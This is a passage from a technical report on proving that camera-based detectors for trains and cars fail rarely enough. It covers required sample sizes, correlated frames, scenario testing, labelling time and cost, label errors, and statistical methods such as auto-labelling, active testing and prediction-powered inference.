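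Their performance target is a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts in each frame. Before computing any outcomes, they fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% and recorded them with a date. They added looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They tested whether an uncertainty threshold selected in one condition still met the limit in another. The paired conditions were near and far distance, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets, each with its own detector.

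At a limit of 1 in 100, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 independent units with no wrong accepted detections. Testing the threshold takes 368, because the test can also show that the detector exceeds the limit, and the 5% error chance is split equally between the two possible conclusions.

When each frame counts as one unit, both datasets have enough data for the limit of 1 in 100 in every condition. Across all the limits, 168 of 240 tests on the 3,769 KITTI frames and 6,019 nuScenes frames had a clear result. At 1 in 1,000, selecting a threshold would alone take 2,995 units without a mistake, more than the selection data for any condition contained. The required sample sizes are also only minimums. The main split had 392 rain frames for selection, but they contained too many mistakes to select a threshold for the position measure at 1 in 100.

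The frames come from only 45 recorded drives in KITTI and 150 scenes of about 20 seconds in nuScenes. If each drive or scene counts as one sample, neither dataset can show that the detector meets any of the three target limits. Only five of the 240 tests gave a clear answer, all on nuScenes at the loose limit of 10%. Even that limit requires 29 drives, and KITTI had only 20 to 22 for selection.

Patel and Jung also divided the data by sequence while still counting frames. The transfers that had consistently exceeded the limit did so again. The loss of clear answers is therefore mainly due to the smaller count.

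Neither count is exactly right. Counting frames exaggerates the evidence, while counting sequences ignores everything that changes within a sequence. Even sequences may not be fully independent, since the nuScenes scenes are often cut from one longer drive with the same car, weather and day. Survey statisticians use a formula for this problem. If each sequence has m frames, and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same sequence, then n frames are worth about

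n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 67 nuScenes scenes used for testing have about 40 frames each, or 2,700 in total. With a ρ of 0.1 they would be worth about 550 independent frames, enough for the test at 1 in 100. With a ρ of 0.5 they would be worth about 130. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to rare failures. Patel and Jung plan to estimate the dependence in future work, and until someone has done so, they treat the sequence as the unit.

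### A separate count for each condition

A sample can be large enough overall and still have too few rain scenes to show much about how a detector performs in rain. The nuScenes validation data contained only 24 daytime rain scenes, with 9 to 12 in each part. Even if the detector made no mistakes in twelve test scenes, Patel and Jung could only show that its rate of wrong detections in rain was below about 26%.

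Results from clear weather are a poor substitute for results from rain. When Patel and Jung counted frames and used a threshold selected in clear weather at the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections was about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections did not reveal this increase, as it rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. The share increased because there were more wrong detections in rain and they were spread differently over the frames. The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain itself may not be the cause.

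To show that a camera meets a limit of 1 in 100 in each of ten conditions separately, developers need 2,990 cases in total. For 95% confidence in all ten results together, they have to divide the 5% error chance by ten, which takes 528 cases per condition, or 5,280 in total. The advantage is that a camera that meets the limit in every condition also meets it for any mix of them, as long as the recordings within each condition are representative.

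The limit can sometimes be looser for a rare condition. Suppose a camera may misread 1 signal in 10,000 overall, and 1 signal in 1,000 appears in snow. If the camera misread 1 in 100 of the signals in snow, those errors would make up only a tenth of the errors allowed overall, and 299 snowy encounters could show that it meets this looser limit. But Wiesbrock's objection to limits on an average also applies here, because a train driving through snow would face the higher risk at every signal. Patel and Jung assume that the same limit applies in every condition.

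Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. California regulators had intervened after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo's low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles did not rule out a problem there, because freeway construction zones make up only a small part of that distance.

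### Can scenario tests support a failure rate?

Many developers of self-driving cars test chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, in addition to driving long distances. They vary details such as speed and weather, and run the tests in simulators, on test tracks or on roads. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) says that the industry largely resists proving safety by distance driven because of the cost and risk. The industry argues that most miles are uneventful, so focusing tests on dangerous situations should find more problems with less driving.

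Zhao and colleagues object that passing a long list of scenarios does not show how often the car will fail in service. Even full coverage of the list shows only which situations the testers tried. Finding many faults may not help much either. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing a hundred of these may improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

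Whether scenario tests find an important fault depends on which type of scenario it affects. Zhao and colleagues analyse a car with a single fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a randomly chosen scenario from real driving. After t such random tests, the chance that the fault is still undiscovered is (1 − q)ᵗ. With q at 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 tests, that is 37%. If the developers instead divide the 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, each type gets 100 tests. If the fault affects only a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 real situations, each test of that type has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing it, and the 100 tests almost certainly find it. But if the fault affects only a type that makes up half of all driving, each test of that type has a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing it, and the chance that all 100 miss it is 98%.

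Testers can estimate a failure rate from scenario tests if they know how common each type of scenario is in real driving and weight the results accordingly, as with the pictures of dogs and cats. They also need to do this within each type, because a search program may have picked the most difficult speeds and distances.

Even when the shares are known, running the same number of tests for each type can give weak evidence. Suppose the car passes all 10,000 tests, 100 for each type, and one type makes up half of all driving. A hundred successes only show that the failure probability for that type is below about 3%, so the overall probability could be as high as 1.5%. If the 10,000 tests had instead been drawn at random from all driving, passing them all would show that the overall probability is below 0.03%. To support a claimed failure rate, developers also have to run many tests of ordinary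 driving, which scenario methods were meant to avoid.

Simulators make it practical to run many tests, but testers then have to show that the car fails as often in simulation as in reality. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the two failure rates. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. The simulator passes after the developers improve it.

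This works for near misses, which are common. If the real failure probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 real scenarios contain no failures. A simulator that understates the failure probability tenfold would probably produce none in 2,000 runs either, so the two results would agree. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that very rare failures cause this problem, and say that testers would also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its makers developed it.

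## The manual work of collecting and labelling

Schäbe and Shubinsky expected the work of collecting and labelling data to limit what engineers can validate. Published figures for road and railway datasets show how much work this takes.

### Deciding what to collect

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), recommends that developers begin with written data requirements. It groups these under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevance concerns how closely the data must match the operating domain, for example whether the test camera sits where the final one will. Completeness concerns the range of conditions, balance concerns how many examples each condition gets, and accuracy mostly concerns the labels.

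Complete coverage soon becomes unmanageable. One example in the guidance is a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. To show a failure probability below 1 in 100 for each combination, the developers would need about 5 million independent cases in total. Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask developers to explain why the gaps do not matter.

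Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) explain in *OSDaR23* that railway recordings also have to show objects several hundred metres away, because a train needs about five times the braking distance of a road vehicle and cannot swerve. Their public dataset from Hamburg is meant for trains that detect obstacles themselves. Possible obstacles include people, animals, rocks, fires and, reportedly, bicycles hanging from the overhead wires. A system that only reads signals has fewer things to recognise, though one type of French signal panel in *FRSign* can show up to 18 different states.

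### Recording

*FRSign* used one train, which ran twice a month on a stretch of line near Paris. If it snows there on one day in fifty, the train would run in snow about once every two years. If an assessor counted each run as an independent unit, 2,995 runs would take 125 years. Counting each signal separately would be much faster, but all the signals on one run share the same day's weather.

Road vehicles are easier to send out, but the makers of driving datasets have often avoided bad weather. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) filmed streets in 50 cities over several months and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) sought out fog, darkness, rain and snow in Switzerland. They then drove every route again in clear daylight so that the people labelling a foggy picture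 could see what was behind the fog.

Most of what a vehicle records is ordinary driving, which developers already have plenty of. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software in the car decide on the spot which moments to keep, based on what the dataset still lacks. This would save storage and labelling, but testers could use the recordings for validation only if they could correct for the changed proportions of driving situations.

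### Events that nobody can stage

Some recordings can't be collected on any budget. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, and write that "gathering data for such events is not practicable". They require a clear rationale for such a gap in the data. A rationale may satisfy a reviewer, but it doesn't show how often the car would fail to detect the child.

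For *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) filmed amateur actors, including children and elderly people, at a railway test centre in Görlitz, in eastern Germany, on one day in April 2024. One person lay on the track and another wore a kangaroo costume. To protect the actors, the train always moved away from them, so the dataset has no film of a train approaching a person. Single frames are still useful for training and testing, but a system that follows movement from frame to frame cannot use them to learn what an approach looks like. The dataset also has no night recordings, and its 61 sequences all come from the same place and day. Even if the sequences counted as independent, a perfect result on all of them would only show a failure probability below about 5%.

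*OSDaR23* includes staged flames and smoke, recorded at a single site. Its suggested split puts parts of that recording into the training, tuning and validation samples. Avoiding this leakage requires leaving fire out of at least one sample.

### Selecting frames and writing the rules

Dataset builders label only some of the images they collect. Cordts and colleagues picked 5,000 images by hand from several hundred thousand frames, aiming for variety. Sakaridis and colleagues chose 4,006, keeping those from the same recording at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) describes a French signal dataset with about 55 images from each of 25 videos, taken at least three seconds apart. A train at 100 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in three seconds, so the same signal may still be in view in the next image.

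They also used an existing object detector to find the images. They set it to report objects even when it was unsure of them, but an image in which it found nothing could not enter the dataset. The signals that are hardest to detect are therefore the most likely to be missing. When people choose frames by hand for variety, nobody can say afterwards how likely each frame was to be chosen, so testers cannot reweight the results properly.

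Before labelling starts, someone has to write down what counts as a correct label, such as whether the box around a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van should cover the visible half or the whole person. For position, Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording the point of the pedestrian closest to the roadway. *OSDaR23* comes with a separate labelling guide. Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues (2026) describe a larger railway dataset in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles*. Each time the rules or the sensors changed, they ran several trial rounds before labelling in quantity.

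### How long labelling takes

The classic figures for labelling time come from photographs and street scenes. In *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a collection of everyday photographs, drawing outlines around 1,000 objects took over 22 hours, or about 79 seconds each. At that rate, 2.5 million objects take 55,000 hours. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) adds the time for naming and finding each object, which brings the total to 122 seconds per object. For street scenes, where labellers assign every part of the picture to a class, Cordts and colleagues report more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control, and less than seven minutes for a rough version. In *ACDC*, bad weather raised the average to 3.3 hours per image. Its labellers went through each picture twice, the second time with the matching clear-weather picture beside it.

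Labelling still takes substantial time in recent work. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), labellers took about 70 seconds per vehicle to mark the parts from which software works out a three-dimensional box. Video takes longer. For *RoboGaze* (2026), labellers marked when something went wrong, and how serious it was, in 914 computer-generated clips of robots. One pass took about 24 times as long as the clip, because they had to watch it repeatedly and then slow it down to find the start and end of each event. The whole job took 456 hours, or half an hour per clip.

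The railway dataset of Diotallevi and colleagues contains 88 minutes of recordings and 7.05 million labels, each for one object in one sensor at one moment. At their peak rate of 140,000 labels a week, with part of the work automated, labelling the dataset would take about 50 weeks. The recordings are divided into 263 sequences. If each sequence counts as one independent case, a system that passed all 263 would still fall short of the 299 cases needed to support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its failure rate. Testing on the entire dataset would also leave no data for training.

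To show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 in one condition, such as snow, developers need 2,995 independent sequences. With 40 labelled frames in each, that makes 119,800 frames. The table multiplies this number by several published labelling times, counting 1,600 hours as a working year. The shortest time comes from *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), in which workers placed icons on the kinds of object they found in a photograph.

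| What people label | Time per frame | Hours for one condition | Working years for ten conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object present (*Neglected Free Lunch*) | 36 seconds | 1,200 | 8 |
| One vehicle in three dimensions (*ToosiCubix*) | 70 seconds | 2,300 | 15 |
| Rough outlines of a street scene (Cordts and colleagues) | 7 minutes | 14,000 | 87 |
| Fine outlines of a street scene (Cordts and colleagues) | 1.5 hours | 179,700 | 1,120 |
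| Fine outlines in bad weather (Sakaridis and colleagues) | 3.3 hours | 395,300 | 2,470 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 300, so whether labelling is the bottleneck depends on the task. The red-and-green camera is near the low end. A signal usually shows the same colour while a train approaches, and *FRSign* labels each sequence with a single state. At 36 seconds each, 2,995 such labels would take 30 hours. Drawing boxes around the signals would take longer, but finding 2,995 independent signals in snow is the harder job.

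Even for detailed outlines, developers can save time by labelling fewer frames per sequence. Each sequence counts as one piece of evidence, so labelling a single frame from each would cut the 179,700 hours to about 4,500. The statistical proof would then cover only single frames, and a detector that fails to detect a person for half a second could pass if the labelled frame came from another moment.

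### Who does the work, and for how much

The *Neglected Free Lunch* team hired 662 people in January 2022 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers labelled 82,783 photographs in four days. Each batch of 20 photographs paid two dollars. The median batch took 12.1 minutes, which works out at $9.92 an hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Half of the batches took longer and so paid less per hour. The team rejected 365 batches and did not pay for them.

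With Amazon's 20% fee, each photograph cost 12 cents, so the 119,800 frames would cost about $14,400. Fine outlines at the same hourly rate would cost about $2.1 million for one condition. The true cost is probably higher, because Cordts and colleagues had the work done in-house and Sakaridis and colleagues used a professional team.

Paying by the piece rewards speed, so quality depends largely on the buyer's rule for accepting work. *Neglected Free Lunch* rejected a batch if the worker had found, on average, less than a third of the kinds of object present, so a worker who found half of them would pass. That rule was reasonable for a study of how people label, but would be far too lax for a safety test. *COCO* was stricter. It had three to five other workers judge each outline, and discarded all work from people whose outlines were consistently poor.

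Checking takes a sizeable share of the labour. *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026) used 16 labellers and four checkers for its three-dimensional boxes. For *RoboGaze*, training the labellers took 49 hours and settling disagreements between them took another 49, together more than a fifth of the total. DB InfraGO, the German rail infrastructure company that commissioned the dataset of Diotallevi and colleagues, re-examined about 5% of the data itself after the labelling company had checked it several times. In a sample of 2,995 cases, 5% is about 150, and if the checker finds no mistakes in those, up to 2% of the labels in the whole sample could still be wrong.

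### Wrong labels in well-known datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test samples of ten popular datasets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each one, or a random selection where there were too many. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches, and was 5.83% for ImageNet. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that the software did not flag.

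In driving data, the most common mistake is a missing label. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers relabel four datasets. Experts then counted the visible objects missing from the original and new labels. The original labels left out 41.5% of the objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels, made with much more effort, still left out 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

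KITTI's figure is high partly because the experts also counted objects in regions its makers had marked "don't care". Most of the missing objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most labellers, the number missing fell to 2.4% of the original labels for KITTI and 3.6% for Cityscapes. That may be good enough for a car in town, but small, distant objects matter most for a train because it needs hundreds of metres to stop.

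Labels can also contain errors that checking by eye would not correct. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres from the vehicle's true position. A rotating laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second to sweep its surroundings, during which a car at motorway speed moves three metres. The labellers had apparently drawn each box where the laser hit the car, but the dataset gives all the boxes the same timestamp. A second labeller looking at the same laser points would put the box in the same wrong place. Nobody can use such labels to test whether a system meets a requirement to locate objects to within 50 centimetres.

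### What wrong labels do to a safety test

Suppose the camera reads all 2,995 signals correctly, but 1% of the labels are wrong. About 30 correct readings then count as failures, and the camera fails a test that allows none. For a 95% chance that 2,995 labels contain no mistakes, the label error rate could be no higher than about 1 in 58,000. Even MNIST, a dataset of simple handwritten digits, has a label error rate of about 1 in 670.

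These labelling mistakes are a nuisance but not dangerous. Someone rechecks the 30 cases and corrects the labels, which restores the camera's perfect score.

Wrong labels are dangerous when they contain the same mistake as the system. If low sun on the lens makes a red signal look green to both the labeller and the camera, the test records a correct reading. How often this happens depends on whether labellers and the camera tend to fail on the same pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated and 1% of the labels are wrong, the wrong labels hide only one failure in a hundred. If half of the camera's failures have a matching wrong label, a camera that fails once in 1,000 cases seems to fail once in 2,000. It then passes the test 22% of the time instead of 5%. A larger sample with the same kind of labels would have the same fault.

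There is evidence that systems learn their labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues tested image classifiers on mislabelled pictures and found that larger classifiers agreed with the wrong label more often, and with the corrected label less often, than smaller ones did. Their explanation is that many label errors are systematic, and a more flexible network learns them along with everything else. Missing labels have a similar effect. If the labeller misses a distant person, a detector that also misses the person is not marked wrong, while a better detector that finds the person is marked as raising a false alarm.

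Reviewing only the apparent failures makes this worse, because it corrects every mistake that counted against the camera and none that counted in its favour. The developers also have to review cases in which camera and label agree. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these cases are actually failures, they would have to recheck 2,995 of them and find no mistake, which means relabelling the entire sample. The second labeller should not see the first answer, because Penquitt and colleagues found that people tend to accept a label already on the screen. This tendency was clear for some kinds of object but barely present for KITTI's street scenes.

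### Cases without an agreed answer

Even careful people sometimes disagree about the right label. Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet, and for 598 of them no answer had a majority. The same was true of 552 of the 725 wrong labels in a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative.

Medical specialists disagree about labels too, and how they settle their disagreements affects a model's measured error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which three retinal specialists labelled images of the eye. The same model made 30% fewer errors when it was scored against labels the specialists had settled by adjudication instead of by majority vote. An assessor who receives an error rate for such a system therefore needs to know how the specialists reached their labels.

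Penquitt and colleagues keep the disagreement between labellers in the data. At least 11 people judge each object, and if seven of 11 say "person", the label is 64% person. This suits research on whether a detector is unsure about the same objects as people are. A safety test still needs a definite failure count, so for signals the developers can use the more cautious answer, which means the camera must not report green if any competent labeller sees red.

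Many dataset makers drop the unclear cases. In both Cityscapes and *ACDC*, the evaluation excludes regions that remain unclear. Dropping them is the kind of leakage that Arp and colleagues warn against, and it can hide most of a system's failures. Suppose 1% of signals are unclear to the labellers, and the camera misreads one in ten of these and 1 in 10,000 of the others. Its failure probability is about 11 in 10,000, but a test without the unclear cases would show 1 in 10,000.

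In many of these cases a right answer exists but is not visible in the picture. The clear-weather pictures in *ACDC* allowed labellers to name things they could not make out in the fog. The control system that set a railway signal may have a record of what the signal showed. A retinal specialist has no such record on the day the picture is taken, and may have to wait to see how the disease develops. Arp and colleagues similarly recommend waiting to label malware until the verdict on a program is stable, because it can change.

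### Documenting and renewing

Someone also has to keep the data generation log that Hawkins and colleagues ask for, which records the decisions made in collecting, processing and adding to the data. If the developers filmed from an experimental vehicle, for instance, the log should include the reasons why the pictures are valid for the final product. An assessor needs the log to judge how frames got into the sample, because the finished dataset does not contain the frames that people or software left out.

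The work continues after the sample is complete. According to Reis and colleagues' summary of the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800, data become outdated as new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets, and recordings made with one set of sensors may not suit another. Condurache proposes a permanent cycle of collecting, relabelling and retraining. Many car makers already run such a cycle, which Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. It keeps the training sample up to date, but the validation sample needs to be renewed separately with fresh recordings.

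A railway that films snow once every two years may update its recordings too slowly to keep up with the changes they need to reflect. If the operator replaces the cameras or the signal lamps during collection, the early recordings may be out of date before the last ones are made.

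## Ways to reduce the manual work

Few developers can pay for the hundreds of working years that detailed labels may take. A system that starts from a pre-trained model needs fewer training labels. Developers can reduce the work further by letting machines label, choosing which cases people label, or using data that come with labels. These methods save far more work on the training sample than on the validation sample. A few wrong training labels usually do limited harm, which the final test can reveal, but wrong labels in the final test can hide the failures it is meant to find.

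### Automatic labelling

A large pre-trained model can propose labels for people to check. Abbaspour and colleagues describe labelling platforms that use SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects in images and video. Experts still check difficult scenes, such as those with bad weather or road users who block one another from view. This saves the most work if people check only some of the labels, so developers need a rule for accepting the rest unchecked.

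*Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a widely used rule of this kind. People label a small batch of examples, and the developers train a labelling model on it. People also label a random sample from the same pool, used only to check the model. Software then looks for the lowest confidence score above which the model's error rate on this random sample, plus a margin for chance, stays within a chosen limit. The model labels everything above that score, people label some of what is left, and the cycle repeats.

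Even a poor model can be useful here. In one test with artificial data, the two classes formed concentric circles, and the model could only separate them with a straight line, which limited it to 50% accuracy overall. The procedure still labelled almost all the points with less than 1% error, because it accepted labels only in regions where a straight line classified the points accurately. With 1,500 human labels for film reviews, the procedure labelled about 14,000 of 20,000 reviews automatically. About 1.6% of those labels were wrong, below the limit of 5%.

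The results were much worse for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, even with an error limit of 10%. With up to 10,000 human labels for training and 2,000 for checking, the procedure accepted no machine labels. With 10,000 for checking, it labelled 32% of the pool, and 9% of those labels were wrong. The collection has 100,000 images, so 20,000 human labels produced at most 32,000 machine labels. When Vishwakarma and colleagues left out the margin for chance, the procedure labelled 44% of the pool, but 13.4% of those labels were wrong, which exceeded the limit.

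Checking machine-made labels can use up much of the labour they save. Under Vishwakarma and colleagues' general guarantee, halving the permitted excess error requires four times as many checking labels. If people find no mistakes, the zero-failure bound requires fewer checks, but showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 machine labels are wrong still takes 2,995 random checks. That is a tiny share of the labels in a training sample of a million pictures, but it would be every label in a validation sample of 2,995.

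*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a way to combine model and expert labels that guarantees a limit on the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset. The user chooses the limit, such as 1%, and the confidence level, such as 95%. Experts label a random selection of cases, which the method uses to work out how uncertain the model can be before its labels become too unreliable. Experts then label every case above that level of uncertainty. The guarantee assumes that the expert labels are correct. It holds even if the model's uncertainty scores are poor, but the experts then have to label more cases.

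The simplest version of the calculation is unsafe when mistakes are rare. It sets the upper limit on the error rate at the average error in the m checked cases plus 1.645 × (standard deviation)/√m. If ten checks reveal no mistakes, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the upper limit is also zero. Candès and colleagues also mention methods that do not rely on this approximation, and a safety case would need one of those.

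### Active learning

In active learning, developers train a model, use it to pick the examples whose labels should improve it the most, have people label those, and train it again. Many versions pick the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed if the data are clean. Suppose every signal with a colour score below some unknown value is red and every signal above it is green. Developers would need about 200 randomly chosen labels to locate that value to within 1% of the range, but only seven if they always label the signal in the middle of the remaining interval. When the scores of reds and greens overlap, a single label no longer rules out half of the interval. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite theory showing that with noisy data, or a model that cannot represent the true rule, active learning may need about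 as many labels as random selection.

A sample chosen this way no longer represents the operating domain. Suppose the camera misreads 1 signal in 1,000, and people label only the 1% of signals it classifies with the least confidence. If it misreads 1 in 20 of those, its measured failure rate is 5%, which is 50 times too high. The sample also misses half of the camera's failures, because the developers would never request labels for signals it misreads with high confidence, such as a red lamp that looks clearly green in low sun.

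Active learning is a method for choosing the training sample, not the validation sample. The auto-labelling procedure of Vishwakarma and colleagues uses uncertainty to choose which training examples people label, but draws its validation examples at random. Wiesbrock likewise warns that combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of conditions with few tests, does not produce a representative sample.

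### Active testing and importance sampling

Developers can correct for a skewed selection if they know how likely each case was to be selected. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) proposed choosing informative test cases and then removing the bias this introduces. The model stays fixed throughout, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) explains, and the aim is to estimate its error more precisely with the same number of labels.

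The simplest estimator weights each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over labelled cases of (ℓ/π)

Here N is the number of cases in the pool, ℓ is 1 if the system failed on a case and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the case is selected for people to label. A case with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 cases.

Suppose the developers have 100,000 unlabeled pictures of red signals and a budget for labeling 2,000 of them. The camera misreads 100 of the 100,000. It reports low confidence on 2,000 pictures, including 90 of the ones it misreads. The other ten are among the 98,000 it reads with confidence.

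With a random selection from the whole pool, people would find two misreadings on average, and each would count as 50. The estimated total would typically be off by about 70, which is most of the true value of 100. Now let people label 1,000 pictures from each group. A low-confidence picture then has a chance of 1 in 2 and a confident one a chance of 1 in 98. People find about 45 misreadings among the low-confidence pictures and, nine times out of ten, none among the confident ones:

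45 × 2 + 0 × 98 = 90

If they find one confident misreading, the estimate rises to 45 × 2 + 1 × 98 = 188. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is about 32 instead of 70. A random selection would need about 8,600 labels to be as precise.

Jumps like the one from 90 to 188 occur in real tests too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares ways of estimating rare failures of language models from 1,024 labelled outputs. The main method matched direct counts down to rates of a few in 100,000, where labelling 1,024 random outputs usually revealed no failure. When the selection contained few of the relevant cases, the importance-sampling estimates, which use weights like those above, were far too low if no rare failure turned up and far too high if one did. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) likewise reports confidence intervals that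 missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

Active testing saves little work when developers must prove that failures are rare. In the example, if people checked 1,000 confident readings and found no mistakes, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of such readings are wrong, which still allows nearly 300 misreadings. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, they would have to label 2,995 confident readings, however well they chose the others. People supply all the labels in this method, so no machine labeller can share the camera's mistakes. But if the camera's own confidence determines which readings people label, they are least likely to see its confident mistakes.

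### Prediction-powered inference

Developers can also use many machine labels together with a few human ones. In prediction-powered inference, described by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, people label a random selection of n cases, and a machine labels those and N others. The estimate is

(average machine label on the N cases) − (average of machine label minus human label on the n cases)

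The part after the minus sign measures the machine's bias and removes it. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends on both sides by

1.96 × √(σ²(machine − human)/n + σ²(machine)/N)

where σ² stands for the variance. The machine can be as bad as it likes without making the estimate biased. However, both sets of cases must come from the same source, and the machine must have learned from other data.

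Suppose people check 1,000 of the camera's readings and find 20 misreadings. A machine judge marks all 20 and raises 20 false alarms, so it marks 4.0% of these readings. On 100,000 further readings it marks 3.8%. The estimate is

3.8% − (4.0% − 2.0%) = 1.8%

In this example the machine labels do not narrow the interval. The judge and the people disagree on 20 cases, as many as the camera misread, so the disagreement varies as much as the misreadings. A later version of the method multiplies every machine label by an adjustable factor λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this version to machine translation. With the best factor here, 0.5, the estimate becomes 1.9% and the margin shrinks from 0.87 to 0.62 percentage points. About 510 human labels with the judge would then be as precise as 1,000 without it.

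With the best λ and plenty of machine labels, the share of human labels saved is approximately ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the machine's scores and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for such planning. In the example, ρ² is 0.49. Relying on the machine's scores alone can give badly wrong results. In one test by Gao and colleagues, intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true value about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined machine and human scores came close to 95%.

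### A limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, machine labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many machine labels the developers add. The theorem covers right-or-wrong verdicts on randomly chosen cases, and a similar limit applies when the judge gives probabilities.

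A judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its usefulness. In the example, the camera is right on 98% of signals, and the judge is right on 98% of the camera's readings. The judge comes close to the limit because it catches every misreading. A judge that caught only ten of the 20 misreadings and raised ten false alarms would be equally accurate but would save only 24% of the human labels. One that approved every reading would also be right 98% of the time but would save none.

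In Dorner and colleagues' tests with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, using models' right-or-wrong verdicts usually saved less than half of the human labelling. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues also summarise earlier studies in which adding machine labels rarely helped more than 50% extra human labels would have.

The limit is looser if the judge is better than the system. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, each human label can be worth up to 2/ε labels. A judge with a hundredth of the camera's mistakes could in theory make one label worth 200. Such a judge is plausible for signals, because the camera has to read them from far away, while a labelling program can use later frames in which the signal is close. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues,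 2026) combines several machine labellers of different price and quality, and sends people the cases on which the chosen machines are least reliable.

Small samples reduce the benefit further. The developers have to estimate λ from the same few human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that below a certain number of labels, the combined estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone. If the machine's labels are uncorrelated with the human ones, the combined estimate is always less precise.

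Rare failures are the most serious problem. If people and the judge agree that the camera read all 1,000 signals correctly, the measured disagreement is zero, so the formula gives an interval with almost no width. But up to 0.3% of the readings could still be failures that the judge overlooks. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are takes 2,995 human labels, the same number as without the judge, unless the developers have other evidence of how often the judge misses a failure.

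### Simulated and generated data

A simulator has the position of every object it places, so it can label its pictures automatically. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. *RailGoerl24* has no scenes in which a train approaches a person on the track, but a railway could simulate them.

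Simulators also make importance sampling easy, because the tester controls the conditions. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish searching for any failure from estimating how probable failure is. For the estimate, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common and gives each failure the weight

(probability of the conditions in reality) / (probability of the conditions in the test)

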